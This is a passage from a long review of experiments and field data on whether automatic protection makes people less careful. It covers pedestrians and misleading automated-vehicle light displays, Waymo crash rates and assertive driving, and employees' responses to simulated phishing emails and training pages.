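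Crossing sooner is a benefit if the signal is right, because it saves time for the pedestrian and the car. But it could also mean that the pedestrian has stopped checking whether the car is slowing down. The displays in that experiment never gave a false signal, so its results don't show whether pedestrians were still checking.

### A car that signalled and did not stop

Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues (2020), in *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading*, used false signals. In a CAVE experiment in Leeds, 60 students and university employees aged 18 to 35 each completed 50 trials beside a single-lane road. An automated vehicle came round a corner at 30 mph. In two thirds of the ordinary trials it braked and stopped 3 metres short of the pedestrian, and in the rest it drove past without slowing.

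The AV's external display was a thick band of white light, which the researchers made brighter after some people overlooked it in pilot tests. The band pulsed in three quarters of the trials in which the car yielded, and in none of the ordinary trials in which it did not. The researchers explained in the consent form that the car was yielding if the light was on, and might or might not yield if it was off.

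That was true for the first 36 trials, and each participant saw the light in 18 of them. In trial 37 the light came on when the car was 38 metres away, but the car kept going at 30 mph and reached the pedestrian in less than three seconds. After 12 more ordinary trials, six of them with the light, the same thing happened in trial 50.

| On the road when the car passed | Light usually came on before braking (28 people) | Light usually came on after braking began (25 people) | Everyone (53 people) |
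| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First failure | 10 (36%) | 9 (36%) | 19 (36%) |
| Second failure | 0 | 5 (20%) | 5 (9%) |

(The paper's abstract gives the figure for the first failure as 35 percent.)

The light clearly caused most of this. Before the first failure, each person had met 12 cars that drove past with the light off, and only four of the 53 people had ever been on the road when one passed. In the failure trial the car also drove at a constant 30 mph, so anyone who waited to see it slow down would have stayed on the kerb. Most who stepped out set off as soon as the light came on.

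Not every pedestrian who was on the road was hit. The lane was just over 2 metres wider than the car, so a pedestrian who had taken one short step was probably clear of it. The car hit some who had walked more than a metre into the road, while other people noticed in time and stepped back.

The two groups in the table differed in when the light came on during ordinary trials, which was a second before the car started to brake for one group and a second after for the other. Kaleefathullah and colleagues expected the early light to be more dangerous, because people learn from it to set off while the car is still at full speed. People used to the late light had always seen the car slowing by the time the light appeared, so they should have noticed sooner that something was wrong. But the same share of each group walked out in the first failure, and only people used to the late light walked out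 in the second.

The researchers suggest that the early light gives people time to wait and check the car's speed, and that people learned to use that time after the first failure. In the trials after that failure, the early-light group entered the road later than before, but so did the other group, so this explanation needs more evidence. The difference also comes from only five people.

Participants learned quickly, and after one failure the number caught out fell from 19 to 5. On a real street, however, some of the 19 would have been hit by a car travelling at 30 mph.

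The table covers 53 people because the researchers excluded seven. In at least 7 of the 18 trials where it was possible, each of these seven had walked in front of a car that didn't stop. One did so 17 times, and some walked straight into the car. Excluding them was reasonable, since people who ignore the danger altogether can't show whether a light makes them more careless. The exclusion also didn't create the main result, because between 32 and 43 percent of the original 60 people were on the road in the first failure, whatever the seven did. But if about one person in eight behaved as though the car could not hurt them, others may have felt the same to a lesser degree.

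### Lights that were meant for someone else

The light in the Leeds experiment could mislead a pedestrian even when it works correctly. An AV might use it to signal that it is yielding to someone further down the road, and another pedestrian could think the signal is meant for them.

In *Hello, is it me you're Stopping for?*, Lee, Sidorov and colleagues (2024) had 30 people wearing headsets each complete 90 trials on a street where two cars were waiting at a red light a little further on. The approaching car braked in every trial. In four out of five trials it was yielding to the pedestrian, and in the rest it was slowing more gently to join the queue. The car had no display, a pulsing band of light or flashing headlights. The display came on whenever the car began to brake, and the researchers did not tell participants what it meant.

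When the car was only joining the queue, participants still crossed in front of it in 54 to 57 percent of trials, whether or not it had a display. Most of these crossings began when the car was about 40 metres away, before they could have learned much from its braking. The displays made more difference at distances between 6 and 39 metres, where a pedestrian has to judge what the car is doing. Participants crossed at those distances in 17 percent of the queue trials with flashing headlights, 11 percent with no display and 7 percent with the light band.

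The flashing headlights also led to more collisions than the light band. British drivers commonly flash their headlights to give way, although this use is not approved in the Highway Code, so participants already knew what the signal usually meant. A familiar signal may be more dangerous than a new one when it is wrong, even if nobody has said it is reliable.

Participants became more cautious over the 90 trials and stopped basing their decisions on the display alone. Practice can thus reduce reliance as well as build it. In the experiment by Kaleefathullah and colleagues, the light had been right 18 times in a row before it failed. In this one, it misled people about once in every five appearances, often enough for them to learn that they had to watch the car. Real displays would presumably fail far less often than either of these, which would give pedestrians long runs of correct signals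 and few chances to learn caution. (As in the Leeds CAVE, one participant seemed not to mind being hit. The researchers excluded this person, whom the car had struck in 17 of the 18 queue trials.)

### Trust after an error

*Overtrust in External Cues of Automated Vehicles* (Holländer, Wintersberger and Butz, 2019) examines how a single display error affects trust. Eighteen people aged 18 to 80 put on a headset and walked along a virtual pavement until a waste container blocked their way. They then decided whether to cross in front of an AV whose display showed either a green walking figure or a yellow hand. The researchers placed a virtual banknote in the middle of the road to encourage them to cross. Each person completed 12 trials, and for nine of the participants the display was wrong in the ninth trial.

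Trust in the display, confidence in the car and the feeling of safety all fell sharply in that trial and recovered in the next one. None of the nine people crossed when the display was wrong, but only about half of them saw the dangerous error, in which the display showed the green figure and the car drove on. The others saw a yellow hand on a car that stopped. This result is too weak to contradict the 36 percent found in the larger Leeds experiment. If the true chance of stepping out were 36 percent, everyone in a group of four or five would still stay on the kerb between 11 and 17 percent of the time.

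The people who saw the yellow hand made a harmless error. They kept waiting even after the car had stopped completely, and told the researchers they did so because of the hand. Taken together, the nine people behaved as if they needed both the display and the car's movement to indicate that it was safe. That is a good rule for pedestrians, but the Leeds participants who walked out did not follow it.

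Holländer and colleagues also report that the two groups differed significantly in how safe they felt and how much confidence they had in the car, and they attribute this to the error. But the group that saw an error gave higher ratings overall, averaging 4.31 out of 5 for safety compared with 3.88 in the other group. The evidence that errors reduce trust is therefore the sudden drop in the ninth trial, not this comparison.

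Repeated errors do more lasting damage to trust. Hensch, Kreißig and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of eHMI Malfunctions on Younger and Elderly Pedestrians' Trust*, showed 36 people videos of a car with a light display in a car park. Average trust on a seven-point scale rose from 4.75 to 5.32 after 18 trials in which the display was always right, then fell to 4.04 after 18 more trials, six of them with errors. People aged 65 and over trusted the display more than younger people throughout, and their opinion of its usefulness fell less after the errors. That could put them at greater risk, although the experiment did not measure whether anyone would have been hit.

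The lasting drop in trust was sensible because the display was wrong a third of the time. The quick recovery after a single error may also be sensible if that error was rare. However, the trust people report only imperfectly predicts what they do. In Leeds, trust fell to about 2 out of 10 during the first failure and recovered most of the way at once, yet far fewer people walked out the second time.

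### Jaywalking for points

These failures involved displays, but pedestrians might also take less care just because a car drives itself. In *Deviant Behavior of Pedestrians*, Şahin, Hemesath and Boll (2022) tested this with a game in which 36 people wearing headsets delivered pizza across a busy street. The traffic came in two waves about 3 seconds apart, and participants could jaywalk through the gap or wait for the second wave to pass.

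The first vehicle of the second wave was either an AV or a car with a human driver. The researchers told participants that AVs would always yield, and in the game the AVs braked as soon as someone stepped onto the road. Participants could ask a human driver to stop by making a hand gesture and pressing a button, which worked half the time.

Participants earned one point for each delivery and a second point if it was on time. In urgent trials, time ran out before the second wave had passed, so participants could earn the second point only by jaywalking. In practice trials, participants experienced a crash and "died", and the researchers falsely told them that dying in the real game would end it and cost them their extra payment.

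When participants had to decide whether to cross without knowing if a human driver would stop, their estimated chance of crossing was 26 percent in front of human drivers and about 73 percent in front of AVs. Some said they crossed in front of AVs "without hesitation", and one did not wait for the blue light that showed the AV was braking.

In a second analysis, Şahin and colleagues tried to equalize the risk by looking only at human drivers whom participants had persuaded to stop. The difference then disappeared, with a 72 percent chance of crossing for human drivers and 71 percent for AVs. They conclude that people responded to the lower risk of a crash rather than to automation itself. This is plausible, but the analysis is weaker than the first, which compares vehicles that the researchers had assigned at random. The second analysis selects trials by what participants did, and for human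 drivers it leaves out those in which someone stepped out without asking the driver to stop.

The game also exaggerated the contrast between the two kinds of car. Its human drivers ran over any participant who had not persuaded them to stop, while most real drivers brake hard for a person in the road. The gap between 26 and 73 percent therefore reflects the difference between unusually dangerous drivers and flawless AVs. Because the AVs never failed, crossing in front of them was a sound decision within the game.

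Time pressure raised the chance of crossing from 35 to 49 percent. The chance was 38 percent when nobody else was at the kerb. A police officer, who caught jaywalkers half the time and took away their points for that delivery, reduced it to 16 percent. A mother and child who waited for the traffic to pass made no difference (39 percent), although most participants said they would behave better in front of children in real life. A man who walked into the road raised it to 74 percent, but he also stopped the traffic, so people who followed him were taking little risk.

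The police officer's effect matters because the risk of a fine, unlike greater liability for collisions, can deter people who are sure that the car will stop. The estimated effect was larger in front of AVs than in front of human drivers, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

### Hesitation in front of driverless cars

Other experiments have found no difference between AVs and ordinary cars, or more hesitation in front of AVs. Nuñez Velasco and colleagues (2019) ran a virtual-reality experiment with 55 people in Delft. According to *Wait or cross?* (Ye, Che and colleagues, 2026), participants who recognised a vehicle as automated said they trusted it more but were generally less inclined to cross in front of it. Perhaps they trusted AVs to drive well in general but were unsure whether this one had seen them.

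Şahin and colleagues describe two more experiments with similar results. In a CAVE study by Dommes and colleagues (2021), pedestrians were more hesitant in front of AVs than in front of conventional cars under some conditions, even though the AVs avoided conflict. The pedestrians seemed to rely mainly on how the vehicles moved. Kalatian and Farooq (2021) found that the 180 people they tested waited longer before crossing when traffic included AVs. But some teenagers in the study worked out that the cars reacted to them and began stepping back and forth in the road to play with the cars.

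Ye and colleagues studied automated truck platoons, in which several trucks follow one another closely. They showed 603 people in China a video of nine automated trucks passing at 20 km/h, with the gaps between them growing from 2 to 9 seconds. Participants pressed a button when they would cross. On average they accepted a gap of 5.35 seconds, and about 10 percent accepted one of 3 seconds or less.

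The researchers then used a statistical model to estimate how trust, perceived risk and everyday habits were related to the accepted gap. Trust in automated trucks affected the gap only indirectly, through perceived risk. People with more trust thought crossing was less risky, and people who thought it less risky accepted shorter gaps. This is the mechanism that risk compensation requires, but the effect was small. Someone whose trust was one standard deviation above average rated the risk 0.17 standard deviations lower, and each standard deviation of perceived risk went with a gap 0.49 standard deviations longer. The more trusting person would therefore accept a gap only 0.08 standard deviations shorter. Perceived risk was about twice as strongly linked to one everyday habit, a tendency to make mistakes as a pedestrian, as it was to trust.

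Even that small effect may not be causal. Participants rated the risk after choosing a gap, so someone who chose a short one might have called it safe to justify the choice. The gaps also came in a fixed order from shortest to longest, so an impatient person would have accepted a short gap whatever they believed about trucks. Because the video included no trucks with human drivers, the experiment can't show whether automation makes people accept shorter gaps.

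### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement probably comes from what researchers told participants. Şahin and colleagues promised participants that AVs would always yield, and the participants crossed boldly. The researchers made this promise to imitate people who have lived with cautious AVs for years, and they suggest it may explain why their results differ from Kalatian and Farooq's. People who have had no such promise may find a driverless car strange and wait to see what it does. Şahin and colleagues also describe an experiment in which AVs kept driving past without yielding. After a few had gone by, participants crossed anyway to save time, evidently giving more weight to what they had heard about the cars' emergency brakes than to what they had just seen.

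The car's movement also affects the results. A pedestrian who can see a car slowing down has little reason to care who or what is driving it, so an experiment that shows the braking early should find little difference between AVs and human drivers. In the pizza game, the AV braked only after the participant had stepped out, so people had to decide based on what they believed about the vehicle, and that belief had as much influence as it could. Both situations occur on real streets, where some pedestrians let the car come close enough to see it slow down and others step into a short gap, relying on a belief that it will.

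Participants learn from how the simulated cars behave, so the effect of practice varies between experiments. A short experiment with a new kind of vehicle probably measures first reactions, which tend to be cautious. After fifty or a hundred trials, participants have learned the rules of that simulator. None of these experiments followed people for months, though a city's residents might take roughly that long to get used to robotaxis.

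Finally, nobody could get hurt, which probably makes people bolder in front of every kind of vehicle. The participants in Leeds who walked under cars are an extreme example. Players in the pizza game could lose money, but that is a milder threat than injury. The percentages who step out are therefore poor forecasts for a real street. The differences between conditions are more trustworthy, but they also depend on the stakes. A player who risks losing a few euros can sensibly accept a chance of several percent of being hit, and will notice the difference between a driver who stops half the time and a car that always stops. On a real street, where people risk their lives, they choose between two very small risks, and even a large proportional difference may be too small in absolute terms to notice.

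## Street observations and crash records of automated vehicles

Outside the simulator, researchers have watched people around real AVs, and robotaxi crash records now cover hundreds of millions of miles.

### Driverless pods in Greenwich

In 2018, four small driverless pods carried passengers along a path in North Greenwich, London, that only pedestrians and cyclists had used before. The pods travelled at about 9 mph, had the word "driverless" on their bodywork and carried a steward who could take over. Hulse used the trial to test whether people felt safer around automated vehicles and took more risks near them.

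Before it began, 267 people who lived or worked in the borough rated the risk of becoming a road casualty in different situations. They thought AVs would be about as dangerous as ordinary vehicles for pedestrians, and more dangerous for passengers. Pedestrians who believe this have no reason to take fewer precautions around AVs. But an earlier British survey by Hulse and two colleagues had found that people expected pedestrians to be safer around AVs, so these opinions may not be very stable.

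During the trial, researchers discreetly watched 330 people encounter a pod. Of the 66 who met one at an unmarked crossing point, 48 percent crossed in front of it, 41 percent crossed behind it and 11 percent waited. In the studies of human-driven vehicles that Hulse uses for comparison, 35 to 40 percent waited. About half of those who crossed in front of a pod set off when it was within 10 metres. A pod covers 10 metres in 2.4 seconds, and an average adult needs 2.6 seconds to cross its lane.

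Hulse accepts that people were bold at first but argues that their boldness faded over the few seconds of a single crossing. Some people who crossed in front of the pod sped up on the way, and some who crossed behind it slowed down, so they were evidently watching it. The study does not show whether people became bolder or more careful during the five weeks of observation.

The crossing data do not support Hulse's conclusion that pedestrians did not take more risks around AVs, because stepping out 10 metres in front of a moving vehicle is risky even if the pedestrian then hurries. The data also do not establish risk compensation. The comparison figures come from other places, where the vehicles were typically ordinary cars, and a pod moving at 9 mph is easier to dodge. No human-driven motor vehicles used the path, so nobody knows how the same people would have treated an equally slow vehicle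 with a driver.

The other 264 people met a pod while walking, jogging or cycling along the path. Of these, 95 percent moved aside when the pod came towards them and 73 percent when it came from behind. In most of the earlier studies of shared spaces, pedestrians took priority over human-driven vehicles more often than they gave way. Hulse suggests that people were unsure what the pods would do. They may also have had less reason to insist on priority, since moving to one side of a path is less trouble than standing and waiting.

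According to Hulse, two other trials produced somewhat different results. Madigan and colleagues (2019) analysed video of AVs on streets in France and Greece and found no evidence that pedestrians and cyclists would stop or change course to give the vehicles priority. This finding is hard to interpret because the analysis combined crossing with passing, and some of the crossings were official ones where people might expect priority anyway. In a small German study, people sometimes refused to move for an AV behind them, and three inattentive pedestrians crossed less than 10 metres in front of one.

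In *Modelling Pedestrian Behaviour in Autonomous Vehicle Encounters Using Naturalistic Dataset*, Al-Haideri and Farooq (2026) studied recordings of 137 adults crossing in front of AVs in Boston and Singapore. They built a model to predict whether each person would speed up or slow down in each one-second step of the crossing. People were more likely to speed up when the car was quickly growing larger in their view, perhaps to get out of its way. This suggests that they were still watching the car, since a pedestrian who relied on it entirely would have no reason to adjust their pace to it. But the model was right only 58 percent of the time, when guessing would be right about half the time, and the study did not compare these crossings with crossings in front of human-driven cars.

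### Comparisons with ordinary cars

Pu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Vehicle-Type-Specific Pedestrian Crash Avoidance Behavior in Safety-Critical Interactions*, did make that comparison, using 11-second recordings from six American cities. They picked out near-conflicts, in which a pedestrian and a vehicle were on course to collide within 5 seconds, and found 411 with the car that made the recordings and 2,404 with other vehicles. The recording car had visible sensors on its roof, so pedestrians could take it for a self-driving car whether or not software was driving it.

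Pedestrians walked at an average of 1.08 metres per second in near-conflicts with this automated car and 1.28 in near-conflicts with other cars. They also reacted sooner to the automated car's movements. Pu and colleagues conclude that people are more cautious around automated vehicles.

The slower walking could just as well reflect trust as caution, because a person who trusts a car to stop has no need to hurry. Hulse describes a study of a redesigned London street where pedestrians accepted shorter gaps and crossed more slowly, and the slower pace suggested that they felt more confident. The quick reactions are better evidence of caution, since they suggest people were paying attention. However, a sample of near-conflicts leaves out everyone who waited at the kerb, and the recording car may have driven more gently than other cars.

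Pu and colleagues also report that pedestrians gave way in 46 percent of near-conflicts with AVs and 37 percent of those with other cars. Their model generated these encounters, so the percentages add little to the observations.

Drivers may leave less room when they cut in front of an automated vehicle. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) analysed recordings made by Waymo robotaxis. Drivers changed lanes directly in front of the Waymo in 706 cases and in front of a nearby human-driven vehicle in 3,172. The median gap was 7.6 metres in front of the Waymo and 9.6 metres in front of the other vehicles. Among vehicles travelling at similar speeds, the difference was still nearly 2 metres.

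Alhuraish and colleagues offer two explanations. Some drivers may deliberately exploit a car they know will give way. Others may feel safer because the Waymo brakes smoothly and reliably, and leave less room without thinking about it. In both cases a bystander takes less care because of the AV's protection. An earlier field experiment also found that drivers accepted shorter gaps around an AV and followed it more closely. Hulse notes that these drivers had received positive information about AVs, which suggests that what people hear about these cars affects how they drive near them.

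The shorter gaps are not clearly more dangerous, though. The typical driver who cut in was going about 7 km/h faster than the Waymo, so the gap was growing. Gaps of less than 5 metres were also rarer in front of the Waymo (9 percent of cases) than in front of other vehicles (14 percent). Waymos tend to leave more space ahead, which changes who can cut in and where. There is also a mistake somewhere in the measurements, because the paper's median for the smallest gap during the whole lane change (12.1 metres) is larger than its median gap at the moment the driver entered the lane, which is impossible. The finding is plausible but needs confirmation from another dataset.

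### Robotaxi crash rates

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation funded by insurers, compared Waymo's crashes with those of human drivers in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The study covers about 50 million driverless miles in four cities from 2021 to 2024, and 222 billion miles driven by people in the same places and years. Per mile, Waymos were in 68 percent fewer crashes of the kind people usually report to the police, and 81 percent fewer crashes that caused injury.

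The main difficulty was deciding which crashes to count. Robotaxi companies have to report even minor scrapes, while human drivers don't report about half of their crashes. IIHS read the companies' reports and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported, which left 64 for Waymo's driverless cars. This selection involved judgement, and the researchers excluded cases in which someone complained of pain but left the scene, which could include a pedestrian the car had bumped.

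Waymo publishes its own comparison with human drivers, covering 271 million driverless miles by June 2026. It includes every crash in which anyone reported an injury, and it adjusts the figures for human drivers to account for unreported crashes and for the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. The table shows the difference from human drivers in both analyses.

| City | Police-reportable crashes, 2021–2024 (IIHS) | Crashes with any injury, to June 2026 (Waymo) |
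| --- | --- | --- |
| Phoenix | −76% | −71% |
| San Francisco | −35% | −90% |
| Los Angeles | −71% | −65% |
| Austin | +4% | −84% |
| Atlanta | – | −87% |
| All cities | −68% | −82% |

The IIHS figure for Austin is based on very few crashes. The San Francisco results are harder to explain, because the city is one of Waymo's weakest in one column and its best in the other. Streetsblog SF (2026) suggests that the IIHS result there may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as police-reportable. If San Francisco police record few minor crashes, human drivers will look safer than they are. Injury crashes are probably the better measure, and the two analyses agree closely on them overall.

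Waymo, unlike IIHS, gives a separate figure for pedestrians. Its cars were in 7 crashes that injured a pedestrian, while human drivers would have been in about 93 over the same distance, a reduction of 93 percent. Because there were only seven crashes, the reduction could be anywhere from roughly 85 to 97 percent, given chance alone. The human benchmark could also be wrong, since Waymo cannot adjust it for the time of day, and Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. But even if the benchmark were twice as high as it should be, the reduction would still be about 85 percent.

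In January 2026, Zipper argued in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* that the question was open. The IIHS study has since answered it for Waymo's cars in these cities, at least for crashes that cause injury. Other companies do not publish their mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates.

### How much compensation the crash rates allow

These rates already reflect how pedestrians behave around the cars. If people step out more carelessly in front of Waymos, the seven injuries include any that result, so risk compensation near these cars has not cancelled their benefit.

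The rates do not show how much pedestrians' behaviour has changed, because they depend on the product of the car's failure rate and the number of dangerous situations. If pedestrians behave around a Waymo as they do around other cars, the seven injuries imply that its failure rate is 7 percent of a human driver's. If pedestrians create ten times as many dangerous situations around a Waymo, the same seven injuries imply a failure rate of 0.7 percent of a human driver's.

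The rates do limit the offset ratio, however. A car can prevent at most 100 percent of injuries, so if Waymos have actually prevented 93 percent, lost caution can have cancelled at most the remaining 7 percent. The offset ratio for these crashes is therefore at most 0.07, or about 0.15 at the pessimistic end of the range. Both figures are far below the upper end of the range for seat belts and helmets. The limit is low because the cars prevent so many injuries, and it would hold even if pedestrians had become much more careless.

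The comparison covers only crashes that Waymo counts, which are those in which something touches the Waymo itself. If a pedestrian steps out, the Waymo stops, and a driver in the next lane hits the pedestrian, that crash is left out. Crashes of this kind were fairly common at the marked crossings that Zegeer and colleagues studied, so the omission could matter if people learn to walk out in front of robotaxis on wide roads.

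Other drivers' behaviour may explain why rear-end crashes have fallen less than other types. Waymo counts 88 rear-end crashes in which someone was hurt, 48 percent fewer than the 169 expected. Streetsblog SF reports that Waymos ran into the back of other vehicles 91 percent less often than human drivers did, so in most of the remaining rear-end crashes another driver probably hit the Waymo. Those drivers may have followed it too closely because they trusted it to drive predictably, or it may have braked when they did not expect it to. The published counts do not separate these explanations.

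People might also become less careful as they get used to the cars. In an analysis of its first 56.7 million miles, Waymo found 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, almost the same as the latest figure. About four fifths of the miles in the current total were driven later, so the reduction for those miles must also be around 93 percent. If people had become steadily more careless and nothing else had changed, the reduction should have shrunk. But Waymo has kept improving its software and has moved into new cities where people had little experience of robotaxis, and either change could hide a growing loss of caution.

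Robotaxi crash records also cannot show whether trust in robotaxis spills over to ordinary cars. If a pedestrian who has learned to trust Waymos steps in front of an ordinary car, the crash appears in the records of human drivers, which would make Waymo look safer by comparison.

### People who take advantage of robotaxis

In June 2023 a reporter for Tech Brew (2023) took five Waymo rides in San Francisco and found that pedestrians and drivers kept well away from the car, apparently unsure whether it would slow down. More recent accounts often describe people taking advantage of robotaxis. The contrast fits the idea that people start out wary and become bolder, but the evidence is anecdotal and comes from different observers.

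Passengers interviewed for *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) complained that the cars were so cautious that other vehicles cut them off. One had ridden in Wuhan, where drivers do not necessarily yield. Changing Lanes' *Robotaxis Have a Bullying Problem* argues that pedestrians, cyclists and drivers in Phoenix are beginning to learn that an automated vehicle will yield even when it has the right of way. Its opening scene, in which a man walks in front of a Waymo against the signal, is imaginary, and the article does not count real cases.

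People can exploit a robotaxi without being careless. One man in Greenwich noticed a pod coming up behind him and deliberately stayed in front of it, making it follow him slowly. He eventually shouted at it and let it through. He delayed the passengers, but he knew where the pod was, and it was moving at little more than walking pace. Changing Lanes predicts that cyclists might stop checking for traffic before they change lanes, which would be more dangerous because a cyclist who does not look cannot tell whether the vehicle behind is a robotaxi.

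Most of these accounts describe delay, as Millard-Ball predicted. Fines might discourage people from obstructing the cars, as the threat of a police officer did in the pizza-delivery game. Robotaxis could in principle record offenders with their cameras. Changing Lanes doubts that any Western city would allow this, and notes that Virginia, Denver, California and New York City have decriminalised jaywalking since 2020. It considers social disapproval more promising, though that would have to influence people who find the cars annoying or funny.

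### Waymo's more assertive driving

Waymo has responded by changing how its cars drive. Bindley (2025), in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, quotes a senior product manager who said the company wanted its cars to be "confidently assertive". He said that overly passive cars disrupt traffic and that Waymo could not have expanded in San Francisco without the change. Witnesses described Waymos setting off from a four-way stop without waiting their turn and making an illegal U-turn in front of two police officers.

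One pedestrian told Bindley that a Waymo began to accelerate as soon as he had passed in front of it in a crosswalk. This caught him off guard, and he correctly guessed that the company had made the cars more aggressive. In WDEF's *Driverless Taxis Display Human-Like Behaviors on San Francisco Streets*, an engineering professor describes a Waymo creeping forward before a pedestrian had finished crossing. Neither pedestrian was hurt.

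These pedestrians, like the bank customers after fraudsters adapted, had an outdated idea of how well they were protected. They had learned from thousands of Waymos that the cars wait, but a software update can change that overnight without any visible sign. Until people notice the change, they take as little care as before around a car that gives them less room. They may become more careful once they notice, which is the aim of the strategy Soni and Fox tested, but no published study has measured whether this has happened in San Francisco.

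The belief that Waymos always yield may never have been accurate. *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) summarises the experience of a Washington Post columnist who recorded more than a dozen Waymos driving past as he tried to use a marked crosswalk. He stepped onto the stripes and waited to see what each car would do. A pedestrian who fully trusted the cars would skip the wait that protected the columnist.

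Earlier video research on self-driving cars in traffic, described in *Walking with Robots* (2026), found that the cars often stop for no obvious reason. Sometimes they appear to be waiting for another car, then move off just as that car does. A pedestrian who sees a stationary robotaxi may wrongly assume that it has stopped for them, much as participants in the Leeds experiments misread the lights. The pedestrian has less time to notice the mistake if the car drives more assertively.

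Any such misunderstandings have not yet caused enough injuries to show up in Waymo's totals. The 271 million miles include the months after people began to notice the more assertive driving, and the reduction in pedestrian injuries did not shrink. But even if the change had doubled pedestrians' risk during those months, it would have added only a few injuries, too few to distinguish from chance.

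## Experiments on email filters, fraud detection and content labels

Email is one of the easiest places to study reliance on automatic protection, because a company can send its own staff harmless fake attacks and record who falls for them. Most of these tests imitate phishing, in which a message poses as a bank, a colleague or the IT department to steal a password or get someone to open a harmful file. Employees protected by a company's email filter are bystanders because the IT department runs the filter.

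An email filter can make employees easier to fool in two ways. Someone who thinks it catches everything may stop checking, which is risk compensation. But a good filter also makes phishing rare, and people are bad at spotting things they rarely see. This rarity effect could cause even an employee who doesn't know about the filter to miss an attack. The remedies differ, because telling staff how often the filter fails might correct false confidence but would not give them more practice at spotting attacks.

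### Fifteen months of test emails

*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) reports an experiment run with a company of more than 56,000 people. Between July 2019 and October 2020, the company sent eight test emails to each of 14,733 randomly chosen employees. It recorded who clicked and who then did something dangerous, such as entering a password or enabling the small programs inside an attached document.

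Half of the employees saw a training page as soon as they did something dangerous. The page told them they had failed a test, explained the signs they had missed, and offered a video and quizzes. The other half saw no training page. A specialist firm had designed the page, and companies widely use similar ones, but the group that got the training did worse, taking 2,730 dangerous actions compared with 2,155 in the other group. In the training group, 801 employees clicked on two or more test emails, compared with 647 in the other group.

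Lain and colleagues suggest that the page gave people a false sense of security. They sent a questionnaire to 1,000 employees, and 151 completed it. Among those who remembered the page, 43 percent said it made them feel safe and 40 percent felt the company was protecting them from bad emails. Some may have thought the company had just stopped a real attack. If so, this is an unusually clear case of perceived protection, because the page blocked nothing.

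The questionnaire is weak evidence for this explanation. About a quarter of the employees in the study did something dangerous, and only half of those would have seen the page, so in a typical group of 151, about 20 people would have seen it. The 43 percent may therefore be fewer than ten people. The answers were also anonymous, so nobody could check whether those who felt safe were the ones who kept failing. Lain and colleagues leave open whether people misunderstood the page or trusted the company's IT department too much.

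The page's effect may also be smaller than the totals suggest, because it could influence only the mistakes people made after their first. The training group made 506 more clicks but had only 154 more repeat clickers. If both groups had the same number of clickers, the training group must have made about 430 of the roughly 500 third and later clicks. That seems unlikely, so some of the difference probably came from first clicks, although Lain and colleagues describe the numbers of people who failed once or never as similar in both groups.

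Employees reported suspicious emails at a steady rate for all 15 months, using a button the company had added to its email program. In the last five months, their reports uncovered 252 real phishing campaigns comprising 28,830 emails. This precaution also protects colleagues, since one early report can help the company stop a campaign before others open the message. An employee who trusts the filter and deletes a strange email without reporting it may be safe but still leave others exposed.

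### Reminders and repeat mistakes

The same research group ran a shorter experiment in 2021 at a Swiss company with about 60,000 employees. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain, Jost and colleagues, 2024) covers 4,554 people who each received three test emails over six weeks. After failing a test, some people saw a training page straight away. Others received an email the next morning, copied to their manager, warning that a second failure would mean compulsory training. A comparison group was told nothing, not even that they had failed. The table covers four of the nine groups and includes only people who failed at least once.

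| What happened after a failure | People who failed at least once | Failed exactly two tests | Failed all three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 127 | 23.6% | 7.9% |
| Training page | 151 | 21.2% | 0.7% |
| Warning email | 136 | 14.0% | 1.5% |
| Both | 143 | 13.3% | 0.7% |

This time the training page helped, though the difference in the last column is between ten people and one. Lain and colleagues credit the reminder rather than the lesson, because the warning email worked about as well without teaching anyone to recognise phishing. In interviews, almost everyone who had seen the page said they had not read it all. Several closed it as soon as they realised the email had been a test.

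The interviews also slightly support the idea of false security. One employee thought the page was "a specific feature that was developed by IT to protect us". Another, who had failed two of the three tests, was confident of never having received a real phishing email at work. A third had recognised two emails as bad but opened them anyway, apparently having learned that bad emails at work are harmless tests. This is a different mistake from trusting the filter, but it also leads people to click. Only 25 of about 200 invited employees agreed to an interview, and the researchers chose mostly people who had failed repeatedly, so these misunderstandings may be much less common in the company as a whole.

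The two experiments may conflict less than they seem to. Employees in the earlier one received a test about every two months, long enough that a reminder could easily wear off, while in the later one the next test came within weeks. Possibly, though neither experiment tested this directly, a page makes people alert for a few weeks but leaves some of them with a lasting belief that the company will catch their mistakes. It could then reduce failures in a short study and increase them in a long one.

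Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, looked for such lasting effects in the records of 19,341 university employees who received up to 17 test emails between 2016 and 2020. Anyone who clicked saw a training page. Of the people who clicked on one test, 20 percent clicked on the next, compared with 9 percent of those who had not. Much of that difference exists because some people click on almost everything. After adjusting for this and for people's earlier behaviour, Hydari and colleagues estimate that a click followed by a training page raised the chance of clicking on the next test by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points.

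The researchers suggest that clicking on something suspicious and getting a friendly page, with no harm done, emboldened people. People who spent at least 20 seconds on the page were somewhat more likely to click next time than people who closed it within 10 seconds. The increase almost disappeared when the page explained the emotions or mental shortcuts that the email had exploited and urged people to report such messages.

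But the university showed a page to everyone who clicked, so the data cannot separate the effect of the page from the effect of clicking. The page designs also went with different emails, which could explain some of the contrast between the designs. The estimated effect of an earlier click was 4.1 points when the next email used none of the same persuasive tricks and 11.1 points when it used exactly the same ones. This fits poorly with a general feeling that the university had made email safe, which should have made people careless with every kind of message. The pattern looks more like a weakness for particular tricks, perhaps with some emboldening as well.

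Other field research suggests that training pages neither help nor harm much. Expert Insights' *Phishing Training Falls Short* summarises a large study in which training reduced failures by only 1.7 percent on average, and between 37 and 51 percent of training sessions lasted zero seconds. People who barely look at a page are unlikely to learn much from it, but a glance may still give them a wrong impression of who is protecting them.

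### When few attacks get through

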